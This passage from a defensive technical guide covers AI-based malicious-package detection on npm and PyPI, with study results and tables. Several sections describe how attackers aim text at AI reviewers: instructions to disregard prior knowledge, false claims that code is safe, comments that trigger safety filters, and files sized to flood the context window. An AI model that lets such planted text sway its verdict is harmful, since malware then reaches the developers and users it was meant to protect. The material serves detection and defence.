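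Retraining did not worsen the detector's performance on the ordinary test samples, but it had a small drawback on real packages. The researchers ran both versions on 122,398 releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days. The retrained detector found 65 obfuscated malicious packages, six more than the original, but it found two fewer unobfuscated ones. Both raised 1,210 false alarms.

These results come from a detector whose adversarial training used 20% of the altered samples, and they depended heavily on that proportion. The researchers tried nine others, and each time the retrained detector found fewer malicious packages than the original. With all the altered samples, it caught only 41% of the malware on PyPI. The researchers chose 20% using the same 80 days of data, so part of its advantage could have been luck, but the 20% detector also did better than the original on a later set of releases,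 by 153 to 147.

The detection rate fell from 95% on MalwareBench to about 69% on the PyPI releases, even without deliberate attacks. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers could count only malware that their detectors flagged or that somebody had reported.

### Choosing the threshold

A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Results for the rule-based scanner GuardDog vary widely with how many false alarms are allowed. *MalTotal* (2026), a paper about another detector, counted any GuardDog alert as an alarm and found that GuardDog caught 93% of the malicious Python packages in MalwareBench. The paper's precision figure implies a false-alarm rate of about 7%. When Montaruli and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms on nearly the same packages, GuardDog caught 7% of the malicious ones.

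They also ran the final version of their own detector on 37 days of PyPI releases. Of about 92,000 releases, 216 were known to be malicious. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their counts.

| Threshold set for a false-alarm rate of | Malicious releases caught, of 216 | False alarms | False alarms per true one | An approval lowers the odds of malice by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
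| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 132 | 19 |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 47 | 9.7 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Montaruli and colleagues recommend the 0.1% setting for PyPI's maintainers, who have about 20 minutes a week to review flagged packages and ended an earlier scanning project after two years because it raised too many false alarms. Roughly half of the alarms at this setting are right, so it works well for alerting reviewers. But it would be a poor way to block packages automatically, because it misses 124 of the 216 malicious releases.

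A company can tolerate a stricter setting because it uses far fewer packages. The researchers applied the 10% threshold to 1,596 releases of packages that a multinational software company depended on. The check raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, on 2.9% of the releases. None of the releases was malicious, so the trial could not measure how often the check misses malicious packages.

It is unclear why the company's packages caused fewer false alarms than PyPI as a whole. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which popular packages caused more false alarms than random ones, because they are larger and more varied. Perhaps the company's dependencies resembled the detector's training data, which included many well-established packages. Whatever the reason, a team can't derive its own false-alarm rate from somebody else's packages.

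### Building a test set

A team can measure how often its own check is wrong by running it on a few dozen malicious samples and a few hundred harmless updates. The malicious samples are live malware, so they should be kept on an isolated machine without credentials, and nobody should install them.

1. Choose malicious packages that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Otherwise, the model may simply remember a package or a report about it. Recent samples also matter for older kinds of detector. One that Guo and colleagues tested caught 87% of the npm malware from 2021 but only 39% of that from 2023, when attackers were writing shorter and plainer code. Registries delete malware once they know about it, but copies often survive on mirrors. Guo and colleagues recovered 4,547 deleted versions this way, using the names and version numbers in public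 advisories.

2. Read every sample to make sure that it is malicious. Of the 9,289 supposedly malicious versions that Guo and colleagues had after removing duplicates, 1,502 were harmless placeholders that npm had put in place of deleted malware. Another 1,367 turned out not to be malicious when three experts reviewed them. Counting these as misses would make a good check look bad.

3. Keep one sample per campaign, meaning a group of packages with the same or nearly the same malicious code. The 92 malicious releases that Montaruli and colleagues caught at the 0.1% setting came from only 22 campaigns. A check that recognises one member of a campaign will probably recognise the others, so 92 such packages provide little more evidence than 22. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also kept one sample per campaign in their test set, which covers packages from January 2025 to July 2026.

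4. For the harmless part, use updates that the project has actually installed in recent months, including the largest packages. The check should receive them in the same form as in the pipeline. If it normally compares a release with the previous one, each sample needs its previous version too. Some of the malicious samples should then be hijacked releases of genuine packages, because a set made up only of lookalike packages doesn't test the comparison.

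5. Decide how many samples the claim requires. A check has to catch 59 out of 59 before the team can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. For a miss rate below 1%, it has to catch 299 out of 299. Few teams will find that many separate campaigns, so they should report the upper bound along with the result. Three misses among 60 samples is a rate of 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%. The same numbers apply to false alarms, where a few hundred harmless updates are easy to find.

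6. Set the prompt and the threshold on one part of the samples and measure the error rates on the rest. If someone changes the prompt after seeing the final results, the team needs new samples for the next measurement.

7. Report the results by file size as well as overall. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, missed 7% of the malicious files in the test by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, but 35% of those with more than 25,000 tokens. They counted a file that the model couldn't read as a miss if it was malicious. A team should do the same if its gate would install the package in that case.

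8. Run the check at least five times on every sample, with the same settings, and note which verdicts change.

The repeated runs are necessary to tell whether a check with a 20% miss rate always misses the same fifth of the malicious packages or misses each package in one run out of five. Rerunning the check on a package helps only in the second case, and only if the gate blocks the package after a single alarm.

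If a single approval is enough to pass the gate, repeating the check makes it more likely that a malicious package gets through. Suppose a check wrongly approves a malicious package in one run out of five, and the pipeline repeats the check each time someone restarts a failed build. After five independent runs, the probability of at least one approval is 67%. Storing the first verdict under the package's hash and reusing it prevents this for an unchanged file, but not when an attacker publishes a slightly different version, which has a new hash and gets a new verdict.

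Alongside the overall miss rate, the team should therefore record how many malicious samples received at least one approval.

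## Text in a package that is addressed to the AI reviewer

A publisher can add text to a package that the model reads but no computer executes, such as a comment, a string that no line of code uses, or a reassuring description in the readme or package.json. This text can raise an AI check's miss rate without changing what the package does, so a sandbox that records the package's behavior won't detect it.

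### Why a claim can change a verdict

Some of this text gives the model false instructions to abandon its task. Other text offers false evidence, such as a claim that somebody has already tested the code. Models learn to give priority to the operator's text, which helps against false instructions but helps less against false evidence, because a reviewer has good reason to consider evidence. Most comments in honest code are true, and they often explain what the code is for. The model therefore weighs a claim of safety together with the code that contradicts it, even though the same person may have written both.

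A claim in a package's text is most likely to sway an AI reviewer when the code is ambiguous. For example, code that reads a cloud credential and sends it to a server is normal in a deployment tool but is theft in a date library. The reviewer may not be able to tell from the file alone which kind of package it is reading, so a comment that falsely describes the package as a deployment tool can mislead it.

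In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the code the same and changing only the explanation submitted with it. They reversed past fixes for known security flaws and submitted the results as pull requests with 15 kinds of false explanation. Eight review agents, each a language model that could search the project's code, then approved or rejected them. Several of the weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the pull requests under two of the explanations but more than half under another. Agents were fooled less often by claims they could check against the change itself, such as a mention of new tests that weren't there, than by claims about things outside it.

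The strongest agents resisted much better. Claude Opus 4.7 described the explanation as fabricated or manipulative in about a quarter of its reviews. The rates don't apply to package checks, because the pull requests reintroduced flaws instead of stealing anything, and the instructions to the agents did not mention security. Each agent reviewed each pull request only once, so some of the differences are due to chance.

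### A package with a message for scanners

In February 2024 somebody uploaded eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 to npm. The name imitates eslint-plugin-unicorn, a popular add-on for the code checker ESLint, and the readme is a copy of the real one. In late 2025 the security company Koi found that version 1.2.1 contained a string addressed to AI scanners, with an instruction to disregard what they knew and a claim that the code was legitimate. No other part of the package used the string.

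The malware was an ordinary install script that collected all environment variables, which often include passwords and tokens, and sent them to an address at Pipedream, a legitimate automation service. The package contained no ESLint rules. When The Hacker News reported the case in December 2025, the package had 18,988 downloads and was still available on npm. The number of victims is unknown because download figures also include mirrors and scanners.

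Nobody has presented evidence that the text fooled a scanner, and Koi writes that it doesn't know whether it did. Koi sells a product that looks for such text, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

The package escaped notice because the vulnerability databases listed only version 1.1.6, which a project of the Open Source Security Foundation had flagged in February 2024, and the attacker kept publishing new versions. A gate that looks up exact version numbers would have let 1.2.1 through. Either of two rules would have stopped it: holding every version of a package that has a malware advisory for an earlier version, or holding any install script that reads the whole environment and contacts an outside address. The first rule needs an exception for genuine packages such as axios, whose maintainers have removed an attacker's versions.

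In July 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) warned that attackers were starting to probe AI systems that review code. Its post, *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, predicts that more malicious packages will carry hidden instructions for AI scanners in comments, readmes and test files. The post gives no example, count or success rate, and is mostly about a group that took over axios and other npm packages. AWS sells a package scanner, Amazon Inspector.

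According to the post, generative AI also lets attackers write coherent, well-commented code with convincing documentation, so broken language and thin readmes reveal malware less often than they did. Any check that reads documentation should therefore give very little weight to a polished readme. Attackers also write for the AI coding assistants that choose packages, not just for the reviewer. ReversingLabs found packages designed to appeal to these assistants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets*.

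### A test on 100 malicious scripts

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) measured how false reassurance in a script affects an AI model's verdict. In March 2026, Cloudflare's researchers found a script for tunnelling traffic that contained thousands of lines of notices to AI systems in several languages. They then took 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, scattered between one and more than 1,000 reassuring comments through each, and asked seven models for a verdict. The study made 18,400 model calls. It does not name the models, but divides them into two groups: cheap, fast models and flagship models.

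| Scripts | Share that the models flagged as malicious |
|---|---|
| No added comments (average of the models) | 67.3% |
| Added comments make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Added comments make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 KB | near 100% |
| Files over 3 MB | 12 to 18% |

A small amount of reassuring text raised the average miss rate from 33% to 47%, but a large amount lowered it because most models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud.

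Cloudflare concludes that the proportion of comments matters more than their number, but file size could explain part of this result. If each comment has about 100 characters, 20 comments make up less than 1% of a file only when the file is larger than 200 KB, and 1,000 comments exceed 25% only when the original script is smaller than 300 KB. The group with under 1% comments would then contain no small scripts, while the group with over 25% would contain only small scripts, nearly all of which the models caught anyway. If the 67.3% covers all 100 scripts, the comparison mixes the effect of the comments with the effect of size. In one size group, adding 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 points.

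The results for individual models are better evidence, because they compare each model with its own baseline. One cheap model caught 90% of the scripts without added comments and 67% when as few as 20 comments were added. Another cheap model did worse with any number of comments than with none. Small numbers of comments hardly changed the results of one of the flagship models, and its detection rate rose from 67% to 76% with 1,000 comments.

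The language of the comments also mattered. One cheap model flagged 14 percentage points more scripts when the comments were in Russian, and two flagship models reacted most strongly to Chinese and Arabic. A model that flags more scripts with Russian comments could also raise false alarms on honest packages by Russian-speaking developers. The study included no harmless scripts, so it did not measure how often this happens.

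The study has further limits as evidence about package checks. The scripts it tested were serverless programs that customers run on Cloudflare's network, not packages. The researchers used a program to write and insert the comments, so an attacker's text might be subtler. They also shortened 47 of the scripts to fit the models' limits. Text can also stop a check from giving any verdict, but the percentages don't show this because they leave out malformed answers, which became common for some flagship models at 1,000 comments.

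### A test that found no effect

Thornton (2026) reached a different conclusion in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*. He wrote 100 short Python, JavaScript and Java samples, each with one known security flaw, and gave them to eight models, once without comments and once with comments that falsely claimed the code was safe. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest at the time.

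The false comments changed the models' detection rates by between −5 and +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them. With the comments, the five commercial models together missed 14 flaws they had caught in the bare code and caught 13 they had missed. Random variation would produce such a balance. Thornton also tried more elaborate false comments on 30 of the samples, and they were no more effective.

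A statistically non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect. By the paper's calculation, five new misses in 100 samples, with no new catches to offset them, would not have reached the usual 5% significance threshold, but that many extra misses would matter for a gate.

File length probably explains much of the disagreement, since the two studies more or less agree on short code. Thornton's samples typically had 15 to 60 lines, so the flaw was never far from the comment that denied it. Cloudflare also started with short excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, where the reassurance was mostly counterproductive.

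They also required different judgements. A model can recognise a database query that an attacker could manipulate from the code alone, and adding a comment that the query is safe doesn't change the query. Whether a tunnelling script is abusive depends partly on who uses it and why. Malicious packages fall between the two. The code shows the theft of environment variables, but it may not show whether a package has a good reason to contact a certain server.

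The scoring also differed, because Thornton counted a flaw as found if the answer contained a certain keyword. A model that mentioned the flaw but accepted the comment's excuse would have been counted as correct, even though a gate would have installed the package. His check of some of the answers suggests that they rarely just repeated the comments (1 in 14), but the sample is too small to be sure. Model strength is a weaker explanation, because three open models in his test caught only 53 to 72% of the flaws and were no easier to mislead.

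The measured effect of telling a model that code is safe depends on which alarms are counted. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) told four older models in the prompt itself that the code had no flaws of a certain type. The share of vulnerable files that DeepSeek V3 flagged fell from 97% to 54%. But without that claim, the model had also flagged 95% of the corrected files, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. When only alarms that named the real flaw are counted, its share fell from 33% to 29%, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 31% to 3%. Both counts matter for a gate, because an alarm for the wrong reason still blocks the package.

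Thornton's comments were all fixed in advance, but attackers do better when they can revise their text after seeing a detector's answers. *ALIBI* (2026) found this with detectors of security flaws. A team should therefore keep the check's prompt and its detailed reasons out of public build logs, and assume that a determined attacker can test and revise text on a similar model.

### Taking the text out before the model reads it

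Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before the analysis. A parser for the programming language should do this, not a simple text search, because the two slashes that open a JavaScript comment also appear in web addresses. *ALIBI* compared four defences and found that removing comments gave the strongest protection on all the detectors it tested.

Deleting comments doesn't remove persuasive text elsewhere in the code. The message in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 was in a string, so it would still have reached the model. Python docstrings, which describe what a function does, are also strings and need a separate rule. The other scanners should still receive the original file, because a program can read its own source and may need data stored in a comment.

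Thornton advises against removing comments, because he found that weaker models lose helpful context. The evidence is thin and rests on DeepSeek Chat, which caught 93% of the flaws with the false comments and 89% after their removal. It also scored 89% on the bare code, and by the paper's own test, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in five. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored higher after the removal than with the false comments.

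A team that doesn't want to choose between checking with or without comments can do both and block the package if either run raises an alarm. In Thornton's test this caught 96% of the flaws, compared with 92 to 94% for single models reading the false comments, although the two figures come from different mixes of samples. Running the check twice doubles the cost and produces more false alarms, which Thornton didn't measure.

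Names can also mislead the model, as when a function called verifyLicence does something else. Thornton cites research in which misleading names made models markedly worse at understanding code. Cloudflare suggests replacing such names with neutral ones, such as variable1, but reports no test of this. A program can replace only the names that the package itself defines, because the names of built-in functions and imported packages show what the code does. Renaming also removes honest names, which help the model, and leaves code that resembles minified code. It is therefore safer to use the renamed code for a second reading, after the original, than for the only one.

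### Telling the model how to read

Another defence is to mark the file as data. The program puts the file between two markers, and the operator's part of the prompt instructs the model to examine everything between them and never treat it as instructions. The markers should be random and new for each request, because a publisher who knows the closing marker can write it into the file.

Fencing works mainly against text that imitates instructions. A false claim inside the fence may still influence the model. A prompt can also warn that comments are untrustworthy. With that warning, the new misses in Thornton's test fell from 14 to 4, but 13 new catches had offset the original 14, so much of the improvement may be chance. *ALIBI* found that warnings in the prompt gave little protection and sometimes made the attacks more successful. A warning is easy to add, so a team may as well include one,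 but shouldn't rely on it.

An AI reviewer is harder to persuade if the prompt replaces the question of whether a package is malicious with narrower ones: which code runs on installation, which files and environment variables it reads, and where it sends data. A comment that calls the package safe doesn't answer any of these. The prompt can also require a file and line number for every answer, which a program can look up. Cloudflare reports better results with questions about one kind of abuse at a time, but gives no figures.

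A fixed list covers only the behaviour that its author thought of. When Thornton made the models trace data through the code in prescribed steps, there were 10 new misses with the false comments, more than with the simple warning. He suspects that the procedure kept the models from noticing unexpected problems. SocketAI missed the package that sabotaged another package's download, and a list about credentials and network traffic would miss it too. The narrow questions should therefore supplement a general one, and an alarm from either should count.

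Giving the model a static analyser's findings to confirm raised detection to 97%, the best result in Thornton's comparison. The test favoured this method because he had made sure beforehand that static analysers could find every flaw. A model that relies on such a tool's warnings may also treat code as safe when the tool reports nothing.

### Keeping the publisher's claims away from the verdict

Melo and colleagues recommend separating what an author claims from the work of checking it. In a package check, one model could receive the code without comments, readme or description and fill in a form listing which files the code reads, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. A second step then compares the form with what the project needs the package for. The publisher's explanation can go to a human reviewer, but it can't cancel a finding.

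The form should have fixed fields, because if the first model writes a free-text summary, it may repeat a reassuring string from the code and pass it to the second step.

Mitropoulos and colleagues tested a simple version of this separation. GitHub Copilot reviewed 34 pull requests that reintroduced known flaws but were described as security improvements. It approved 6 and gave unclear advice on another 6. When the researchers told it to ignore the description and look only at the code, it recognised the problem in all 12. With the coding agent Claude Code, deleting the description and adding the same instruction restored detection in 94% of cases. The tests were small, and the attackers did not revise their text to get past the defence.

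The drawback is that some honest packages look suspicious without an explanation. For example, a deployment tool has to read cloud credentials, and the model may flag it if the input doesn't include the tool's purpose. The team can write a sentence describing that purpose when it first adopts the package. Nobody has written such a sentence for transitive dependencies, so more of them will go to a human reviewer.

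### Treating the text as a reason to block

An ordinary package has no reason to contain text assuring an analyser that it is safe. A team can therefore search for such text before the model runs and hold the package regardless of the model's verdict. Koi's scanner found eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 this way. The rule applies whether or not the text would have fooled the model. It also catches some text with other aims, such as making the model refuse to answer or, if the model can run commands, making it misuse the pipeline's credentials.

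Some legitimate packages contain text that looks like instructions to an AI reviewer. Libraries for building AI agents contain prompts, security tools contain sample injections for testing, and many projects contain instructions for coding agents. Cloudflare warns that a check could misclassify legitimate AI applications. A reasonable compromise is to automatically block a package with such text if it has nothing to do with AI, and otherwise to hold it until a person has read the text.

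A search that finds nothing is not evidence that a package is safe. The rules contain only phrases somebody has thought of, and a false comment written like an ordinary developer's matches none of them. Thornton tried about 30 such patterns and passed the matches to the models as warnings, but the models still found none of the flaws they had missed. Thornton says the comments hadn't caused those misses.

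### Checking whether the defences work

A team can test how easily text in a package changes its check's result by extending the test set from the previous section. The team copies each malicious sample, adds a few false assurances to the copy and changes nothing else. It then runs the complete check, including any step that removes comments, five times on each version.

The team should count how many verdicts change from malicious to clean, and how many change the other way. If the two numbers are about equal, as in Thornton's test, the model's ordinary variation is enough to explain the changes. If clearly more verdicts change to clean, the text is influencing the model. The samples should include large files, because a test with only short ones would probably have missed the weakness that Cloudflare found. Adding the same text to harmless packages shows how many false alarms the defences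 cause.

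## Files left unread and checks that return no verdict

An AI check can let a malicious package through because the model never read the harmful file. SocketAI, for example, classifies a package as malicious if any file scores above 0.5. An unread file has no score, so a gate that applies only this rule can install the package. The error is in the program around the model, which treats the unread file as if it had been checked and found harmless.

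### How a missing verdict becomes an approval

When a check gives no verdict, a gate fails open if it installs the package and fails closed if it doesn't. A gate can fail open without anyone deciding that it should. A script may start with the result "clean" and change it only when an alarm arrives. Or someone may have set the pipeline to continue after an error in the checking step, so that a broken scanner wouldn't delay a release.

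It is safer to mark every file "no verdict" at the start and change that status only after the check returns a complete answer in the expected format. The gate then compares the verdicts with the list of files in the package archive and approves the package only if every file has a verdict. The list has to come from the archive because a check's own list leaves out the files it skipped.

Coverage is the share of files for which a check completes its analysis. If a gate fails open, its real miss rate depends on the coverage of malicious files:

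real miss rate = (1 − coverage) + coverage × miss rate on the files the model reads

Suppose the model reads 70% of the malicious files and misses 10% of those. If the gate lets unread files through, 37% of the malicious files get past it, made up of the 30% the model couldn't read and the 7% it missed. If the gate holds unread files instead, only the 7% get past. An attacker who can reliably make a file unreadable will always get it through a gate that passes unread files, however good the model is.

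A check may return no verdict because the file is too large, the analysis takes too long, the answer is malformed or a safety filter blocks the answer. Such failures are common enough to plan for. In the indicator task of Ryan and colleagues, 30% of the answers were unusable, and CHASE timed out on 33 of 3,000 packages. These failures at least leave a trace in the log. It is harder to notice that a check returned "clean" without reading the harmful code, which may be in an unsupported file type, at an address from which the package downloads code at run time, or in a transitive dependency.

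### How a large file uses up the context window

Context windows often hold 200,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, according to Noirot Ferrand and colleagues. The file and the check's instructions must both fit in this space. If a file is too large, a check can split it across several requests, cut it off at the limit or skip it. Cutting it off is the most misleading option because the model returns a normal-looking verdict after reading only part of the file.

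Obfuscation makes code longer and increases the number of tokens per character. The program that divides text into tokens uses few tokens for common words but splits random strings into many. "Hello World" takes 2 tokens, while the shorter machine-generated name \_0x50e6 takes 6. When the researchers ran a one-line program that prints a greeting through an ordinary obfuscation tool, it grew from 6 tokens to 790.

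Bundling has the same effect, though developers usually do it for legitimate reasons. They combine their own code and the libraries it needs into one or a few files, which simplifies distribution and lets web pages load faster. The result can be several megabytes, with the package's own code making up only a small part. A few malicious lines in such a file are easy to overlook even if the whole file fits into the model's context window.

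In June 2026, the Miasma variant of Shai-Hulud used an extreme form of this technique when it compromised ai-sdk-ollama, a package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads. The attackers stored their code as a list of 1,338,787 numbers, which the program turned back into code when it ran. Even at one token per number, the list would not fit in a context window of a million tokens.

Smaller payloads can also be too long for an AI check to read. The payload that spread from keyv in August was 728 KB, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. At roughly 250,000 tokens per megabyte, that is about 180,000 tokens, and obfuscation would raise the count. A check with a 200,000-token context window might not have been able to fit it.

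### Shortening the file before the model reads it

CASHEWS, which Noirot Ferrand and colleagues presented in September 2026, prepares JavaScript files so that more of them fit. All four authors list Socket as an affiliation, and the company funded the work and labelled the packages. The program works in four steps:

1. Decoding: CASHEWS looks for known kinds of disguise, such as encoded text, shuffled lists of strings, or encrypted text whose key is in the same file, and writes the plain code in their place. Because one layer often hides another, it repeats this for up to 20 rounds. Some strings become readable only after part of the package's own code has run, so CASHEWS runs that part in a sandbox for at most five seconds.
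2. Extraction: It recognises the markers that six common bundling tools leave between modules, and separates the modules from each other. It also extracts strings that turn out to be JavaScript. A check can store its verdict on each module and reuse it when another package contains the same one.
3. Slicing: It removes functions that nothing calls, then keeps the lines that can influence a sensitive operation, such as a web request, or the functions that the package offers to other programs.
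4. Abbreviation: It shortens long names and values and notes how much it has removed. It keeps the first 48 and last 8 characters of a long web address, because the host name may show where stolen data goes.

CASHEWS also deletes comments. If the file is still too large, CASHEWS picks the three extracted pieces with the most sensitive operations and data sources and sends each to the model separately.

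The slicer of Nguyen and colleagues produced nothing for 44% of their malicious packages. CASHEWS is less likely to discard the malicious part because it keeps the original code if it finds no sensitive operation or if the code can build and run further code, and it doesn't slice very complex files. However, it could slice only 27% of the large files in the test.

Decoding can change a verdict. DeepSeek V4 Flash described one obfuscated package as probably a legitimate library for Google Ads. After CASHEWS decoded the package, the model reported that a function named as if it validated licences sent system information and licence credentials to an outside address. CASHEWS couldn't decode the payload in another package and only shortened it, but the model's score still rose from 0.3 to 0.9.

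### The test on 512 large files

The researchers collected 4,884 npm files, half of them malicious. They focused on the 512 files with more than 25,000 tokens, of which 166 were malicious and 346 harmless. Three inexpensive models classified each file, once in a single request and once in SocketAI's three stages. The table compares the original files with the output of CASHEWS, including the fallback.

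| Model and method | Coverage | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Model cost for all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, single request | 69.5% → 100% | 36.7% → 21.1% | 1.2% → 2.9% | $1.63 → $2.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, single request | 69.7% → 100% | 34.9% → 19.3% | 0% → 0% | $6.26 → $12.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, single request | 69.7% → 100% | 34.3% → 15.7% | 0% → 0.9% | $4.67 → $9.34 |
| GPT-5 nano, three stages | 69.1% → 98.8% | 30.1% → 16.3% | 1.2% → 2.6% | $8.84 → $12.26 |
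| GPT-5.6 Luna, three stages | 85.7% → 99.4% | 28.3% → 20.5% | 0.9% → 0.9% | $50.37 → $51.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, three stages | 69.1% → 100% | 40.4% → 22.3% | 0% → 0.9% | $14.97 → $21.43 |

In the largest improvement, 18.6 percentage points, DeepSeek caught 31 more of the 166 malicious files, but this came with three false alarms. GPT-5 nano's false alarms rose from 4 to 10 in the single request. With CASHEWS, two of the three models also missed fewer files in a single request than in three stages, so a team could avoid paying for the extra calls.

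Without the fallback, coverage stopped at 78.5% in five of the six settings. With it, the researchers count a file as covered once the model has read three pieces, although some bundles contain hundreds of modules, so the coverage figures overstate how much code the model read. They found malicious code that the fallback had left out because its piece ranked below the top three. A gate should therefore record such files as partly read and not treat approval of three pieces as approval of the whole file.

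CASHEWS made it cheaper to analyse files that the models could already read, but the total cost rose because the models now also read files they had skipped before. The paper's headline saving of 34.6% therefore doesn't apply to the totals in the table. The most expensive single-request setting cost only about 2.4 cents per file. Preparation took 30 seconds for the median large file and about three minutes for files above 250,000 tokens.

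CASHEWS can make detection worse on smaller files. Across all 4,884 files, where coverage was already at least 96.7% without it, CASHEWS raised the miss rate of GPT-5.6 Luna in three stages from 9.5% to 13.1%. It makes sense to use it only on files above a certain size and send the rest unchanged.

All the miss rates in the table assume a gate that fails open, meaning that unread files are treated as harmless. The researchers made this choice because nobody could review that many files by hand across the whole npm registry. A single project has far fewer packages and could hold those with unread files instead, but many of them would be harmless. In Luna's single-request test, 155 of the original files went unread. Luna missed 58 malicious files in all, including any it left unread, so at least 97 of the unread files were harmless. That is at least 28% of all the harmless files in the test.

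By the same count, at most 35% of the malicious files were too large to read, so a file's being too large is very weak evidence of whether it is malicious. A team that holds such files does so because it doesn't know what is in them.

The test included only malware in JavaScript files, and the attackers had not adapted to CASHEWS. The researchers acknowledge that somebody who knows the program could arrange code so that slicing or abbreviation removes the malicious part, which is another reason to give the rule-based scanners the original file. Even after preprocessing, the models missed 16 to 22% of the malicious files. In Cloudflare's study, models flagged no more than 18% of the malicious scripts over 3 MB.

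### Text that triggers a safety filter

Many AI services have a safety filter separate from the model. It checks the input and output, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it detects a forbidden subject. In June 2026, versions of the Shai-Hulud worm carried text apparently meant to trigger such filters.

Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes malicious PyPI packages whose payload file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and passages on forbidden subjects. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* identifies these subjects as nuclear and biological weapons. Socket had by then linked 471 package versions on npm and PyPI to the wider campaign, but it doesn't say how many contained such text.

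Security companies disagree about the purpose of the text in these packages. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* cites an analysis by StepSecurity, which read the text in the PyPI packages as an instruction to report the package as clean. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, examined an npm sample for JFrog and found no request for a clean verdict. He thinks the text only had to make the check stop. The samples may have differed, and Socket considers several effects possible, including refusals and confused answers. A team should prepare for both refusals and false clean verdicts, because a gate that fails closed blocks a package when the check refuses to answer but can still accept a false clean verdict.

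Cohen gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them: in chatbots, through an API (the interface that programs use), in the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local machine. Claude's filter blocked the analysis every time. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but Gemini's filter blocked the answer through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden payload.

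In the blocked cases, the model was often starting to identify the problem. Cohen describes answers that had already mentioned the suspicious code, the obfuscation and the planted text when the filter deleted them and showed a refusal instead. A check that receives the answer piece by piece could save these partial findings. They would be a good reason to hold the package, but the pipeline should never approve a package based on an unfinished answer.

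A company that sells package scanning ran this test on one file. Cohen doesn't give model versions or say how often he repeated each attempt, and he expects the results to change as providers adjust their filters. Tom's Hardware's *Hades malware campaign now tricks AI bots by injecting text* mentions a user whose chat with Anthropic's Fable also stopped on the file, though it calls this unscientific. The Gemini result still shows that a successful trial in a chat window doesn't guarantee success through the API, so a team has to test the exact connection its pipeline uses.

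A filter that examines the whole file will react to the text wherever it appears. The text's position matters more for an agent that reads from top to bottom, because text at the beginning can stop the agent before it reaches any code. Deleting comments before the check would have removed the text that Socket describes.

Attackers also combine methods. A news item on Socket's *cy-npm-test* page, which is otherwise about an unrelated package, reports an npm package with prompt injection, comments that trigger safety filters, obfuscated code and enough text to flood the context window. The item doesn't say whether any of this worked. If a gate responds to a refusal by trying another model, the second model may fail because of the file's size. The gate therefore needs a limit on attempts, after which the package stays on hold.

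### Code outside the files that the model reads

In the same June wave, attackers published malicious versions of six Python packages for bioinformatics, including embiggen and ensmallen. They put the trigger in a compiled extension, a file of machine code that Python loads along with the package, so the Python source could look normal. The extension launched the JavaScript payload as soon as a program imported the package. A check that reads only Python files could correctly judge all of those files clean and still approve the malware.

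Scientific computing packages often need compiled files for speed, so a rule against all compiled files would block much of that software. It is more practical to hold an update if a compiled file is new, or has changed without a corresponding change in the source. In a Python package, a JavaScript file next to the compiled file is another warning sign, and Socket lists this pairing among the things to look for.

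Another package from that wave, langchain-core-mcp, contained a loader but no payload. Its startup file downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and then searched the other installed packages for a payload. Socket suggests that the attackers may have been repairing an unreliable loader, forgotten to include the payload, or been testing an attack spread over two packages. A reviewer doesn't have to know which explanation is right, because an ordinary Python package has no reason to download a program at startup and run whatever file it finds.

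Each package needs its own verdict because the harmful part may be in a dependency. In the PromptMink campaign, useful-looking packages brought in malware through secondary dependencies, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The gate should therefore compare the old and new lockfiles and hold the entire update until every added or changed package has a verdict. The check should also read all packages new to the project together, in case an attack is split between them.

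A check that only reads the archive can't see code that the package downloads at run time. Even if the check fetches that code, the attacker can change it after the approval. A sandbox may reveal the download if the malware runs there. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the February packages with lookalike names skipped the delay before their second stage on CI machines. They detected these machines by the environment variables that services such as GitHub Actions and Jenkins set. A sandbox with the same variables and some fake credentials would therefore have been more likely to record the second stage than one that resembled a developer's laptop. A run that shows nothing suspicious is still weak evidence that a package is safe, since malware can wait for something the sandbox lacks, as the DevGating packages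 did.

### A rule for each kind of missing verdict

Cohen and Zscaler both advise against treating a scanner's refusal to analyse a file as a pass. Zscaler would escalate the file, and Cohen would send it to a static analyser, a sandbox or a person. This advice is sound, but neither specifies which of these to use. The best choice depends on why the scanner refused.

| Cause | How it shows | What the gate should do | If that doesn't settle it |
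|---|---|---|---|
| File too large | The file has more tokens than the check sent to the model | Shorten or split it, and run static rules on the original | Run a sandbox, then ask a person to read the changes |
| Timeout or outage | No answer arrives in time | Retry twice, then try another provider | Hold until the service returns |
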